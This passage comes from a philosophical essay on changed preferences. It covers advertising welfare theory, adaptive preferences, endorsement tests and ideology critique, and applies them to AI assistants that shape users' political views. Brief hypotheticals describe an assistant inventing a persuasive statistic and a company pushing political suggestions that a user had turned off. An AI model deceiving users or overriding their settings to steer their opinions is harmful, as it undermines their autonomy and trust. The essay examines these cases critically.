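where $\Delta W$ is the change in welfare for buyers and seller together, $\Delta \Pi$ is the change in profit, $Q$ is the quantity that people were already buying and $\Delta P$ is the rise in price. At the most profitable level of advertising, a little more or less makes almost no difference to profit, so $\Delta \Pi$ is about zero and $\Delta W$ is negative. The firm used real resources on its last few advertisements, and part of what it earned in return was money it took from existing customers by charging them more.

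The result is ingenious because it avoids a choice between the earlier tastes and the later ones, but it does so only for small changes. The scarf campaign moved the woman's valuation by £4, and her £2 gain or loss is too big to ignore. The result for monopolies also assumes that advertising raises prices, and Bagwell finds the evidence for that mixed.

Shapiro (1980), in a comment also called *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that the argument fails when there is more than one consumer. The argument assumes that the people who would value the goods most by the later tastes were already getting them before the campaign. Suppose a little extra advertising reaches somebody who had never thought about scarves and now values one at £15. If she buys it for £8, she gains £7 by her later tastes, which the calculation leaves out.

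Other critics said that Dixit and Norman had also left out existing customers' greater enjoyment. Before the campaign, the man's scarf was worth £2 more to him than he paid for it. Now it is worth £3 more than he pays, so by their calculation he has gained £1. This calculation judges each situation by the tastes he has in it, whereas Dixit and Norman apply one set of tastes to both. It is legitimate only if a pound's worth of satisfaction under the old tastes equals a pound's worth under the new.

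### Tastes that never change

One way to guarantee this is to deny that the tastes changed. Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. Becker and Murphy's *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993) applied the idea to advertisements, treating them as something people consume together with the product. Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes* compares this to popcorn and films. Going to the cinema makes people want popcorn, but no one would say the film altered their preferences.

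A person's utility is written $U(A, X, Y)$, where $A$ is the amount of advertising, $X$ the amount of the advertised good and $Y$ everything else. The function $U$ stays fixed, and more advertising makes an extra unit of the good worth more. So the woman always valued an unadvertised scarf at £6 and an advertised one at £10, and there are no earlier and later tastes to choose between. The baseline is how well off she would have been without the advertisement, judged by her fixed preferences.

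This need not excuse advertisers, because an advertisement can make people want a product while making them feel worse, for example by arousing envy or guilt. Suppose the advertisement makes the woman feel shabby, which she would pay £5 to avoid, and buying the scarf leaves her £2 better off than not buying it. She buys it willingly but is still £3 worse off than if she had never seen the advertisement. Gary Becker thought it easier in some ways to explain how consumers behave if many advertisements lower their utility. On this view, television companies provide programmes to compensate people for watching the commercials. But Bagwell points out that someone who dislikes the poster on a passing bus cannot avoid seeing it and gets no compensation.

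Changing the baseline can reverse the conclusion that a monopolist advertises too much. If people enjoy its advertisements and more advertising would not raise the price, the firm advertises too little, because it cannot charge for all the enjoyment it provides. Bagwell also gives an example in which a monopolist advertises too little even though advertising raises the price.

The theory is weak because nobody can observe the permanent preferences it assumes. If a message changes people's choices, an economist can say that they always preferred the new choice in the presence of that message. The same reasoning would imply that a cult member always preferred joining to leaving, given enough sermons. Such claims would be hard to prove false, so they are of little use for telling persuasion from manipulation. In the 1977 version, an advertisement works by making people believe that they get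 more from the product, whether or not they are right, so lies and facts can play the same role in the theory.

### Free choice and competing influences

Two German economists, Viktor Vanberg and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, suggested ways to respect people's preferences while accepting that they can change. Vanberg thinks economists should stop calculating utilities and look at what people choose. People can only choose by the preferences they have at the time, so the woman's £10 is the figure that counts, provided that her choice is voluntary and informed. If experts think she is making a mistake, they may inform her but not overrule her.

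But learning about an influence does not always undo its effect. Halpern and colleagues (2013) asked seriously ill patients to choose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. Comfort was chosen by 77% of patients when the form had it already ticked, 66% when nothing was ticked, and 43% when prolonging life was ticked. The researchers then told the patients about the pre-ticked boxes and let them change their answers, but only 2 of the 132 did. Perhaps many of them had no settled preference that the information could reveal.

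Changing tastes can also lead people back to where they started. Suppose a persuasive shopkeeper talks the woman into swapping her scarf and £1 for a hat, then the hat and £1 for a pair of gloves, and finally the gloves and £1 for her old scarf. She makes each swap voluntarily and gains by her tastes at the time, but she ends up with the same scarf and £3 less. Von Weizsäcker answers that a series of changes counts as progress only if it does not lead back to its starting point. People who have gone through it should not want to go back to the start, although the changes may have produced their contentment.

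His other condition is competition. People constantly influence one another's preferences, and he accepts the resulting preferences as a measure of their welfare as long as no single influence has a monopoly. This turns the exception that Hayek conceded into a rule. It also makes the baseline a society in which people hear from competing influences, so nobody has to work out what people would have wanted without any influence.

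Competition may be necessary, but it is probably not sufficient. Someone who faces many options can end up relying on the default, and a second opinion is of little use to a person until she has had some practice questioning her own wants. Rival influences can also agree on the point that matters, as the car makers do. Several AI companies might compete fiercely for customers with assistants that all lean the same way on taxation. The rule also needs exceptions. Parents have something close to a monopoly of deliberate influence over a small child, and liberal societies mostly let them keep it, though they also make her go to school, where she will hear from other people.

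## When does adapting to circumstances corrupt a preference?

Galbraith worried about wants that grow because somebody has something to sell. Wants can also shrink because people cannot get what they would like. In the fable, a fox fails to reach a bunch of grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster made this fox the standard example of an *adaptive preference*, a preference someone forms in response to limited options.

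Elster asked in *Sour grapes* (1982) why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if the options open to them have already shaped those wants. Suppose a farmer fences off his vineyard and defends the fence by saying that no fox wants grapes. He is right, but only because the fence changed what the foxes want. Yet everyone adjusts their wants to what is available, and most of this adjustment seems harmless, so a critic needs a way to identify the harmful cases.

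### The fox's mistake

Elster had a fairly narrow process in mind. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, the fox finds it painful to want grapes he cannot reach and stops wanting them without realising why. He could instead have admitted that the grapes looked delicious and deliberately learned to like fruit that grows lower down. Elster called this *character planning* and thought it more compatible with autonomy, because the fox would have chosen the change himself.

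He also distinguished adaptation from learning. Nussbaum explains in *Women and Human Development* that what people learn from experience tends to stay with them, whereas adaptive preferences are easy to reverse. For example, someone may prefer the city while she lives there and the country once she moves there.

But adjusting a desire without noticing can't be what makes a preference suspect, because people do it far too often. Nussbaum points out that children who want to fly like birds eventually drop the wish and are probably better off for it. As a child, she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Hardly anyone gives up such an ambition deliberately, and it would be odd to distrust a philosopher's love of philosophy because her earlier wish to sing had faded without her noticing.

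People can also seem to have adapted their preferences when those preferences have not changed. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, imagines a teenager whose first choice is to compose great music and whose second is to study philosophy. She discovers that she lacks the talent for music and studies philosophy. If she would still choose music given the talent, she has only taken her second choice. Her preference is adaptive in an interesting sense only if she now prefers philosophy to music even supposing that she could have been a great composer. Similarly, a fox who leaves the grapes alone because the climb is dangerous may like grapes as much as ever.

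This matters when somebody uses people's choices to justify their circumstances. The teenager's choice of philosophy over law does not mean she consented to losing music. If someone had wrongly deprived her of a musical career, her energetic pursuit of the next best option would not excuse them.

Enoch thinks genuine adaptation is usually irrational in one respect. Suppose someone offers you a lot of money to believe that the number of stars is even. You have a reason to want the belief, but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the pain of wanting unreachable grapes is a reason to get rid of the desire, but it does not make the grapes any worse. Even so, adapting can be very sensible overall, and a preference that is irrational in this way can still be the person's own. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* goes further and argues that many of these preferences are fully rational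 and worth pursuing. So a critic probably needs a better reason to discount an adapted preference than its irrationality.

### Contentment under deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen raised the problem about people in much worse situations than the fox's. Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* quotes a 1988 passage in which Sen described beggars without hope, dominated housewives and the long-term unemployed, who take pleasure in small mercies because they have to go on living. A government that measured need by asking people how satisfied they were would conclude that these people needed rather little. As Begon notes, they are not obviously fooling themselves. Many know that they are suffering and work hard to suppress it. Sen's examples therefore give us reason to doubt contentment as a measure of deprivation, whether or not the contented person is mistaken.

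Nussbaum's examples come from women she met in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them, and she did not protest because she thought this was just the way things were. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked to severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about it, and had not thought of themselves as malnourished, until the government sent in a consciousness-raising programme. After that they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They told Nussbaum, almost in chorus, that the biggest change in their lives was that they were cleaner now.

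The programme is awkward for anyone who objects to outside influence as such, because it deliberately changed what a whole village wanted. Nussbaum knows that critics accuse feminists of brainwashing women in this way, but she points out that the women are happy with the improvements and would not choose to go back. Their satisfaction is some evidence in the programme's favour, but the programme helped to produce it, just as poverty had helped to produce their earlier satisfaction.

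Her main defence, which does not depend on either, is to argue for a baseline list of capabilities, meaning things that every person should be able to do or be, such as being well nourished and safe from assault. On this view, the women's earlier contentment was a bad guide to policy because it reconciled them to living below that baseline. She also wants governments to secure these capabilities but leave people free not to use them, so a person with plenty of food may still decide to fast. Such a list makes it easy to judge that people should not have to live with dirty water, but it would be much harder to use one to decide whether the public ought to like inheritance tax.

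### Hidden causes

The philosopher Ben Colburn tries to keep what is right in Elster's account without condemning every unnoticed adjustment. As Begon presents his view, a preference is adaptive if it comes from a covert influence, meaning one that could no longer explain the preference if the person were aware of it. The fox cannot say, "I find these grapes sour because I can't reach them." Once he sees that this is the cause, he must either find another reason to think them sour or admit that he wants them.

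Begon compares two people who gave up their childhood ambitions. One learns that she did so because she lacked the talent, and she can accept that as a good reason and carry on. The other learns that she abandoned science because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her. She does not believe women are unsuited to science, so she cannot accept the teacher's influence as a good reason, and she may want to reconsider.

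The baseline here is what a person would want, given her present convictions, if she knew what had influenced her. An advantage of this baseline is that it doesn't require imagining her without any upbringing. But the same influences may have shaped her present convictions. A woman who has completely absorbed sexist norms can learn exactly how she came to prefer staying at home and approve of every step. Theories that rely on reflective endorsement face the same difficulty, which gets worse as the influence becomes more thorough.

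People are also good at finding replacement reasons. In the study by Halpern and colleagues, nearly all the seriously ill patients kept their choice of care after learning that the form had come with a box already ticked. Presumably none of them would have said they wanted comfort because of a tick. Colburn's test would have to distinguish any who had a better reason all along from any who thought of one on the spot.

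### Basic flourishing

The philosopher Serene Khader thinks that accounts based on missing autonomy misidentify what is wrong with adaptive preferences. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book, quotes her definition of an adaptive preference: it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we believe she might give it up if she examined it and experienced better conditions. Khader avoids saying that the conditions caused the preference because she does not want to portray people as mere victims of their surroundings.

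Her baseline is a minimally good human life. She leaves it vague on purpose, so that development workers and the people they hope to help can fill in the details together. She also warns that outsiders may mistake somebody's choice among bad options for what that person really prefers. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a woman risks exposure to HIV because she could lose her income and physical safety if she angers her husband. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for deprivation.

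The reviewer is not persuaded that autonomy is irrelevant to adaptive preferences. Khader argues partly from the bad effects of telling people that their preferences are not autonomous, but those effects do not show that the preferences are autonomous. The reviewer also wonders why a sensible choice under bad conditions should count as an adaptive preference, since only the conditions need changing.

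For a theory of manipulation, the greater difficulty is that preferences instilled by foul means can pass a test based on flourishing. Enoch raises this against any view that judges preferences by their content. Suppose that a health app lies to its users about their blood tests and so gives them a lasting love of exercise. The preference is consistent with flourishing, but the lie still seems to matter. Judging by content can also lead us to condemn a preference that someone formed by acceptable means. Virginia Woolf described a woman so unselfish that she took the leg of the chicken and sat in the draught. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, suggests that if a man in a fairly equal society had come to the same preferences by reflection, we might find him strange but almost admirable.

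Khader's test is also of little use in ordinary politics. People can flourish while supporting high taxes or low ones, so neither opinion would count as corrupted, no matter how people came to hold it.

### Setting aside what people say about their own lives

Any of these criteria gives an outsider grounds for discounting a person's own account of her life, and people have abused such grounds before. Disabled people on average report being about as satisfied with their lives as other people, sometimes more so, and many refuse cures. Non-disabled people have found this so surprising that it is called the "disability paradox". One explanation is that disabled people's preferences have adapted to a misfortune. This explanation is suspect because it would prevent any disabled person's testimony from counting against the belief that disability is a tragedy. Begon cites the philosopher Elizabeth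 Barnes, who warns that wrongly diagnosing adapted preferences can entrench existing biases. Other critics have accused Western feminists of treating women in poor countries as "dupes of patriarchy".

The insult may lie partly in assuming that an adapted person must be irrational. Many people do not make that assumption. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that respondents often thought she had adapted but still tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and true to her identity. Their opinion does not settle whether her attitudes were free.

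Begon's solution is to ask what the preference is being used for. Imagine a disabled woman who decides not to apply to university because the universities near her exclude and mistreat disabled students. Her decision is rational and may be a good guide to what is best for her at the moment, but it is a bad guide to what she is owed. A minister could not cite the lack of applications as proof that the universities are fine. Enoch replies to the charge of insult similarly, by locating the fault in the person's situation. This removes much of the offence, but perhaps not all. If the woman sincerely thinks that university is not for people like her, and the state overrules her on what she is entitled to, she may still feel insulted even if she is told that her reasoning is sound.

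### Injustice in the history of a preference

Enoch counts a preference as less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it "in the appropriate way". His main example is a woman in a strongly patriarchal community who starves herself so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. Even if she fully endorses this preference, she acquired it from a social order that routinely violates her rights, and Enoch thinks that in following it she is more like a pawn in someone else's game than the author of her own life. Aesop's fox is different because nobody wronged him. If Aesop had stolen the fox's grapes to have a story to tell, the fox's new dislike of grapes would have been less than fully autonomous.

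The phrase "in the appropriate way" is meant to exclude preferences that an injustice causes only by accident. Enoch imagines that someone kidnaps him and holds him for years in a room with little but a piano. He comes to love playing, and still does after his release. The kidnapping was a terrible injustice, and he would not play if it had not happened, but his love of the piano seems to be his own because the injustice was incidental to it. Enoch admits that he has no precise account of when an injustice is incidental to a preference and when it is not.

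He treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A preference is less autonomous if the injustice behind it was more serious, or if that injustice played a larger role in forming it relative to other causes. A person can later make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway. Even a preference with very little autonomy does not automatically give the state a reason to interfere.

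The baseline is a history in which nobody violated the person's rights. This fits many ordinary judgements about upbringing. Parents who teach their daughter to love chess shape her preferences without wronging her, but they would wrong her if they beat her until she loved it. To apply the criterion, though, someone has to know what counts as an injustice, and people disagree about that.

Suppose Rosa and Martin live in a country where a few rich owners control most of the newspapers and television channels, and support for an inheritance tax has fallen for twenty years. Rosa believes that citizens have a right to a roughly equal say in public debate. She concludes that the owners have violated this right, and that voters' dislike of the tax is not fully autonomous because the violation produced it. Martin believes that owners may publish what they like, so he sees no injustice and nothing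 wrong with the voters' opinion.

Then a new government sets up a public broadcaster, makes every household pay for it, and support for the tax recovers. Martin regards the compulsory fee as theft, and he now says that injustice has shaped public opinion. Rosa thinks the fee is fair. Both hold consistent views, and each can use Enoch's criterion to discount voters who agree with the other.

Their positions are not quite symmetrical. Even if Martin is right that the fee is unjust, it may only have exposed people to the broadcaster, as the kidnapping only put the pianist in a room with a piano. Martin could answer that the broadcaster would not exist without the fee, but the pianist would not have been in the room without the kidnapping either. In Rosa's complaint, the unequal say is both the injustice and the means by which the owners changed people's minds. So the criterion gives them something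 to argue about besides their theories of justice, though it cannot show that Martin is wrong about newspaper owners.

Enoch does not think this kind of disagreement is a serious objection. He argues that we rarely need a full theory of justice because we can usually rely on clear cases. He also rejects the demand that such judgements be neutral between people's moral views, though he accepts that citizens must sometimes set questions of justice aside to live together. Relying on clear cases seems right for the starving woman, and Rosa and Martin would probably also agree about an owner who had his rivals' journalists beaten up. But accusations of manipulating a whole public often concern arrangements like media ownership, where there is no agreement to rely on, and Martin may have picked up his views on ownership from the newspapers.

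Pettigrew raises a different objection, that unjust conditions sometimes produce preferences that seem perfectly autonomous. He describes a gay man in a severely homophobic society who has always preferred to solve his problems alone. The man cannot stop police intimidation or attacks in the street by himself, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over the years he comes to value working with others for its own sake, and he would now choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression changed his preference by removing the option he used to favour, but it would be strange to say that his commitment is not fully his own.

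In another of Pettigrew's cases, a society leaves boys uncorrected because it thinks men are naturally wise, but criticises girls for being selfish or cruel. This is unjust to the girls, yet they grow up with the sounder values. Enoch could reply that these people have since made their preferences their own, or that the injustice did not operate in the appropriate way. Either reply may be correct, but both rely on the parts of his theory that he says need more work.

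Pettigrew also suspects that the criterion is circular. In his example, the roles open to women involve caring for others, the roles open to men reward looking after oneself, and each sex develops moderate preferences for the roles it will get. Whether this society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether the women's preferences are corrupted, since otherwise everyone has what they want. But on Enoch's view, whether their preferences are corrupted depends on whether the society is oppressive. Enoch's paper partly answers this by requiring that the injustice not consist in the damage to autonomy it is supposed to explain. For example, there would be no circle if a law barred women from other work and this violated their rights regardless of what they wanted. The objection is much stronger against someone who thinks that people who are satisfied have no grounds for complaint.

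### Room and resources

Pettigrew offers an alternative in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, published on the Blog of the APA. He agrees that unjust social pressure matters, but he thinks that whether consent based on a preference is fully effective depends on how the pressure changed that preference. He discusses three main cases.

- **The ornament.** You admire an ornament at a friend's house and she offers it to you. She always wants others to have what they want, because her family punished her whenever she wanted something for herself. Really having selfless preferences was safer than pretending to have them, since she would never slip up.
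- **The risky surgery.** A patient has an illness that will leave him unable to work, and he agrees to an operation that may cure or kill him. All his life, films, lessons and his parents have taught him that only productive lives are valuable. He believes this and his preferences follow.
- **Holt's child.** Holt has never wanted children. Society penalises childless people in many ways, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure until Holt gives in. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees it. Pretend play, which used to seem dull, now seems to be part of forming a bond.

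Pettigrew thinks you do some wrong by taking the ornament, though less than if you had threatened your friend, and that the surgeon does not act well by operating. But if Holt later agrees to have a second child, that consent is fully effective. The friend had little room to decide for herself what to want. The patient may have had that room but lacked the resources to use it, such as other ways of thinking about the value of a life. Holt's preference, by contrast, changed through attention to what raising a child is like. The people who pressured Holt into parenthood treated Holt unjustly but left Holt free to form their own view of it.

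The baseline is therefore a person with enough freedom and resources to form their own view. A critic can apply it without guessing what someone would have wanted in a just society. The critic can ask who would have punished that person for thinking differently, and what else they had the chance to read or hear.

Holt's case is less secure than it looks, because a parent cannot give a child back and so has a strong motive to find childcare rewarding, much as the fox has a motive to find the grapes sour. Unlike the fox, who has never tasted the grapes, Holt has spent years with the child. But people can also talk themselves into liking something they know very well, and an observer may find this hard to distinguish from attention.

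It is also unclear how much room and how many alternatives are enough. Many loving parents raise a child in one religion and tell her little about others. Pettigrew sets aside pressure from a just society, so his account does not settle whether such a child's faith is any less her own. Rosa and Martin would still disagree about whether the newspapers' influence was unjust, but they could probably now agree on how many different views of inheritance tax a typical voter had come across.

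### Adaptation without an influencer

Dale Dorsey argued in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017) that a preference's being adaptive explains nothing in itself. The rival criteria tend to support him. Under each of them, a preference is corrupted by something other than adaptation, such as a hidden cause or an injustice, which can also corrupt preferences that were never a response to scarcity. A man who grows up with servants and thinks that other people exist to wait on him has not adapted to any shortage, but his preference for being served is at least as suspect as the fox's preference.

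Dorsey's point is especially useful for claims about AI, because adaptation does not need an influencer. The fox stopped wanting the grapes without anyone persuading him. According to Nussbaum, Elster treated desires that someone else deliberately induces as a separate category from adaptive ones. So a critic could prove that a whole population had adapted its wants to its circumstances without showing that anyone had manipulated it. People can also be manipulated without any shortage of options, as when the man lied to his aunt about her daughter but left her free to write any will she liked.

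AI systems can cause ordinary adaptation. Suppose a bank closes most of its branches and offers its customers a chatbot, and two years later most of them say they prefer it. They may mean that they prefer it to a branch forty miles away, in which case they are making the best of the remaining options. If they would now choose it over a clerk at a nearby branch, they may have adapted like the fox, or they may have used the chatbot, paid attention and found that they liked it, as Holt did with parenthood. A satisfaction survey would not distinguish these possibilities, but reopening a branch would help. Whichever explanation is right, the bank could not justify the closures by citing preferences that the closures produced, even if the chatbot never tried to persuade anybody.

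Political persuasion fits the model less well. A chatbot that argues for a tax does not remove the option of opposing it, and chatbots do not usually punish people for disagreeing, so the ornament case is of little help here. The surgery case is a closer parallel. If most people learned about politics from a few assistants that all presented one view of taxation as the only sensible one, they might lack the resources to think otherwise, even if every statement they read was true.

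Whether assistants have this effect would depend on what people read before. Someone who grew up with a single newspaper may meet more opposing arguments in an afternoon with a chatbot than in the previous ten years. Pettigrew's cases all involve injustice, so a critic who relied on them would also have to explain what was unjust about the narrowing. That would be fairly easy if a company had arranged it to protect its profits, but much harder if millions of people had simply chosen the same product because it was useful.

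## Is it enough that people approve of what they have come to want?

Holt came to value parenthood, and the women in Andhra Pradesh came to want clean water. They were all glad of the change afterwards. Perhaps outsiders should not call a change in someone's preferences corrupt if that person approves of it. A critic who thinks so is using an *endorsement test*. The test is attractive because the baseline comes from the people whose preferences changed, so the critic does not have to persuade them to accept a list of capabilities or a theory of justice.

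People can approve of a change before it happens, after it happens, or at both times. In the invented case of the AI assistant and the policy, 30 of every 100 people who changed their minds would have approved in advance, and 85 approve now. Those numbers add up to 115, so between 15 and 30 people must belong to both groups. A critic who requires approval at both times would therefore accept at most 30 of the changes, compared with 85 if approval afterwards is enough. The dispute is about the 55 to 70 people who approve now but would not have approved in advance.

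Both figures are less informative than they look, because they may only repeat what a person thought of the policy when she was asked. Someone who opposes a policy thinks supporting it would be a mistake, so she is unlikely to approve in advance of coming to support it. Once she has changed her mind, she thinks she was wrong before, so she is naturally pleased with the change. It is more useful to ask what she thinks of the way her mind changed. An opponent might be willing to hear good arguments for the policy, and a convert might be annoyed to learn that the assistant had invented the statistic that persuaded her.

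### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of what it means to endorse one's own desires. People want things, such as a drug, but they also have desires about their desires, such as a wish not to act on the craving. Pomona College's course notes on his 1971 paper discuss an unwilling addict, whose will is not free because it is not the will he wants to have.

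This helps a critic of addictive products. If a woman watches short videos for three hours every evening but wishes she wanted to read instead, her viewing record is poor evidence that she really wants to watch them. But a persuader may change both what people want and what they want to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that on accounts like Frankfurt's, it does not matter where the higher-order desires came from. On these accounts, an addict who does not object to his addiction counts as governing himself. The same is presumably true of a man whose teachers trained him to want his party's victory and to be proud of wanting it.

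The obvious objection is that his teachers are governing him. We could ask whether he approves of his pride, and then whether he approves of that approval, but the same training could have produced every answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt responded to worries about this kind of regress by appealing to a person's decisive commitments, and later to satisfaction, meaning that the person feels no restlessness or resistance. This ends the regress, but a man whose teachers had trained him thoroughly would feel no restlessness either.

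### Learning where a preference came from

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman therefore takes the preference's history into account. On his view, a person is not autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how it developed would make her disown it. He imagines a woman who remains devoted to revolutionary politics only because of a kidnapping and torture she has forgotten. If she would reject her politics on finding this out, her autonomy is in doubt. A man who thinks his parents were too strict but accepts how he turned out still meets Christman's condition, because it concerns his attitude to the trait, not to his upbringing.

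This seems to improve on an earlier version, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (2020). In that version, Christman asked whether the person resisted the desire as it developed, or would have resisted it if she had paid attention. A boy who fought every piano lesson might fail that test even if he grew up to love the piano.

A person can also pass Christman's test with mixed feelings about a trait, provided she does not feel it as an alien constraint that she wants to get rid of. She need not have questioned it before. A review of his book *The Politics of Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes that his account allows for a life of deep and unquestioned commitments. So a devout woman can be autonomous even if she has her faith because her parents took her to church, as long as she would keep it after reflecting on that.

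A critic could apply this to the 85 contented converts by showing them what the assistant had said, including anything false or misleading, and asking again whether they approve. The charge of manipulation would look weaker if nearly all of them still did. If most were now angry, their earlier approval would be weak evidence against that charge.

But Christman's condition has the same weakness as Colburn's test of hidden causes, because people's standards for judging a preference's history are also taught. Suppose Ada's parents taught her that the village elders are the best guide to how to live, and Bea's parents taught her to distrust anyone in authority. Both women learn that they came to favour vaccination because somebody in authority recommended it. Ada keeps the preference because, by her standards, it came from an excellent source. Bea drops it, although the authority in her case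 was an honest doctor who explained the evidence. Both women have reflected carefully and reached the conclusions that their upbringings made likely.

Christman anticipates part of this problem. He requires that nothing distort the reflection in a way that guarantees its result. His examples of such distortion are drugs, torture and an education that severely limits the chance to raise questions. This deals with the worst cases, but in milder ones someone has to decide whether Ada's education was limited enough to disqualify her approval, and that person will use standards learned from others.

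The regress would be fatal if a baseline had to be free of all influence, but it is less damaging if we only want to judge one influence, because the baseline then only has to be free of that one. A mechanic of fifty may have got his ideas about evidence from his parents, his school and thirty years of finding out why cars won't start. Those ideas are not neutral, but he did not get them from an AI assistant that came out last year, so he can use them to judge what it has done to his opinions. A child who learned to read and argue with the same assistant's help will find it harder to judge what it has done to hers. Her approval in twenty years will be weaker evidence than the mechanic's, even if she feels just as sure.

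### Asking beforehand

Approval in advance has the advantage that the influence cannot have produced it. But nobody could educate a child on these terms, because a four-year-old cannot give considered approval to learning to read, let alone to becoming an honest person. In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), the philosopher Matthew Clayton argues that because children cannot consent, parents should not enrol them in a religion or any other contested view of how to live. Many parents would find this far too strict, but even Clayton lets them teach children to treat other people justly. So he does not require advance approval for every value that a child acquires, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

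Adults' moral improvement raises a similar difficulty. A man who grew up despising the people across the river might take a job alongside them and lose his contempt within a year. The prospect would have disgusted him beforehand. If we required his approval in advance, he could veto the change because of the prejudice it would remove.

Sometimes people also cannot know what they would be approving. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Her most famous example is a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it tell you that it is wonderful, but they are judging it as vampires. Before the change you don't know enough to judge it, and afterwards it has altered the values you judge it by. Both answers are therefore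 doubtful, and they could agree without being any more reliable.

Most political persuasion involves changes that are easier to imagine. A person who opposes a tax can imagine fairly well what it would be like to support it, and she probably knows people who do. Her advance objection is therefore better informed than Holt's dislike of parenthood was. It still may not be a good reason to protect her from arguments, because she has not yet heard them.

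Advance approval works better when people approve a kind of influence rather than its result. A student who signs up for a philosophy course cannot approve in advance of the conclusions she will reach, but she can agree to let a lecturer argue with her. Someone could also switch on a setting that lets an assistant challenge her political views. This allows large changes of mind and gives her some control over who attempts them. But most people never agree in advance to the influence of newspapers, colleagues and advertisements.

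### Approval that nobody gave

The 30% in the invented case *would have* approved, but nobody asked them. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, examines whether such approval can matter. One reason for doubt is that hypothetical consent seems as useless as hypothetical water is to a thirsty person. Another is that it may add nothing to the reasons behind it. An unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to live, and her wish to live seems a good enough reason for the transfusion on its own.

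Enoch answers that actual consent protects both *nonalienation*, which means living by one's own deep commitments, and *sovereignty*, which means having the last word. He compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is terrified of needles and regards his fear as a nuisance. The other is a Christian Scientist whose refusal expresses a religious commitment central to who she is. Enoch thinks that the doctor may treat the frightened man, but that treating the Christian Scientist is more troubling because it is a kind of assault on her self. Her religion matters here because she is deeply committed to it, whether or not the doctor thinks it true, and another deep commitment that led her to refuse would matter in the same way.

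He adds that the difference between the patients would remain even if the Christian Scientist were perfectly happy about the transfusion afterwards. If he is right, later approval cannot be the only test.

Sovereignty can matter even when no deep commitment is at stake. Enoch imagines that his daughter, who worries about his health, refuses to pass him the salt. He has no deep attachment to salt, but it is his dinner and he has asked for it. She cannot justify her refusal by pointing out that he would have decided differently under other conditions.

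Hypothetical approval can show that a new preference fits what a person already cared about. Suppose a woman has long campaigned against child poverty, and an assistant truthfully tells her that a proposed tax would pay for school meals. She comes to support the tax, and it is reasonable to say that she would have approved of the change. But suppose she had turned off political suggestions and the company had the assistant make them anyway. The company overrode a decision that was hers to make, and her hypothetical approval does not excuse that. The company also has less reason than the doctor to rely on hypothetical approval, because it can ask its users through the assistant, while the doctor has to guess because his patient is unconscious.

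### When a power produces its own approval

In politics, people's approval often serves to justify somebody's power over them. The philosopher Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, argues that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. He calls this the critical theory principle, and he starts from the idea that might does not make right. A king cannot justify his rule by pointing to his soldiers, so he cannot justify it by pointing to a crowd that his soldiers have trained to cheer.

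Williams thought the principle sound but admitted that it is hard to say what "produced by" means. The phrase cannot cover everything that a powerful person causes others to believe, since compulsory schooling causes people to believe Pythagoras's theorem. Elsewhere he imagined people at the bottom of a hierarchy asking why they think it just, and realising that they do so only because instructors from the upper ranks taught them to. The instructors have authority on the matter only if the hierarchy is just, and they would have an obvious motive to teach that it is just even if it were not. Once people see this, they no longer have a reason to believe the instructors. Pupils in a geography class have more reason to believe their teacher, who has no obvious motive to lie about rivers and whose lessons suggest how one might check.

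Christman asks whether people would in fact disown what they had learned, and sufficiently devoted subjects might not. Williams's reasoning adds to Christman's condition by showing why they ought to reconsider, whether or not they do.

Aytac and Rossi (2023), in *Ideology Critique without Morality*, develop a test of this kind that does not require the critic to decide first what is just. Their simplest example is a society in which men stay in power because most people believe that "father has everyone's best interests at heart". The belief fails as a justification if hierarchical power explains why it is so widespread and if the belief's persistence helps to preserve the social order that depends on that power.

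Aytac and Rossi regard the fault as a matter of evidence. A journal editor would be reckless to let a scholar referee her own paper, even if she were its best critic. People of every rank tend to accept information that suits their own group, but those at the top can spread their beliefs further and shield them from challenge. They apply this argument to patriarchal politics in the Middle East and North Africa, where rulers have used the state to preserve the father's authority within the family and then justified their own authority by presenting themselves as fathers of the nation. The belief that fathers should rule might be true, but its popularity under these conditions is no evidence for it.

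Unlike Enoch's injustice criterion, this gives Rosa and Martin a way to make progress. They can investigate whether the newspaper owners' power explains why people dislike the inheritance tax, and whether that dislike helps the owners keep their wealth and power. Martin can accept the answers while still believing that owners may publish what they like.

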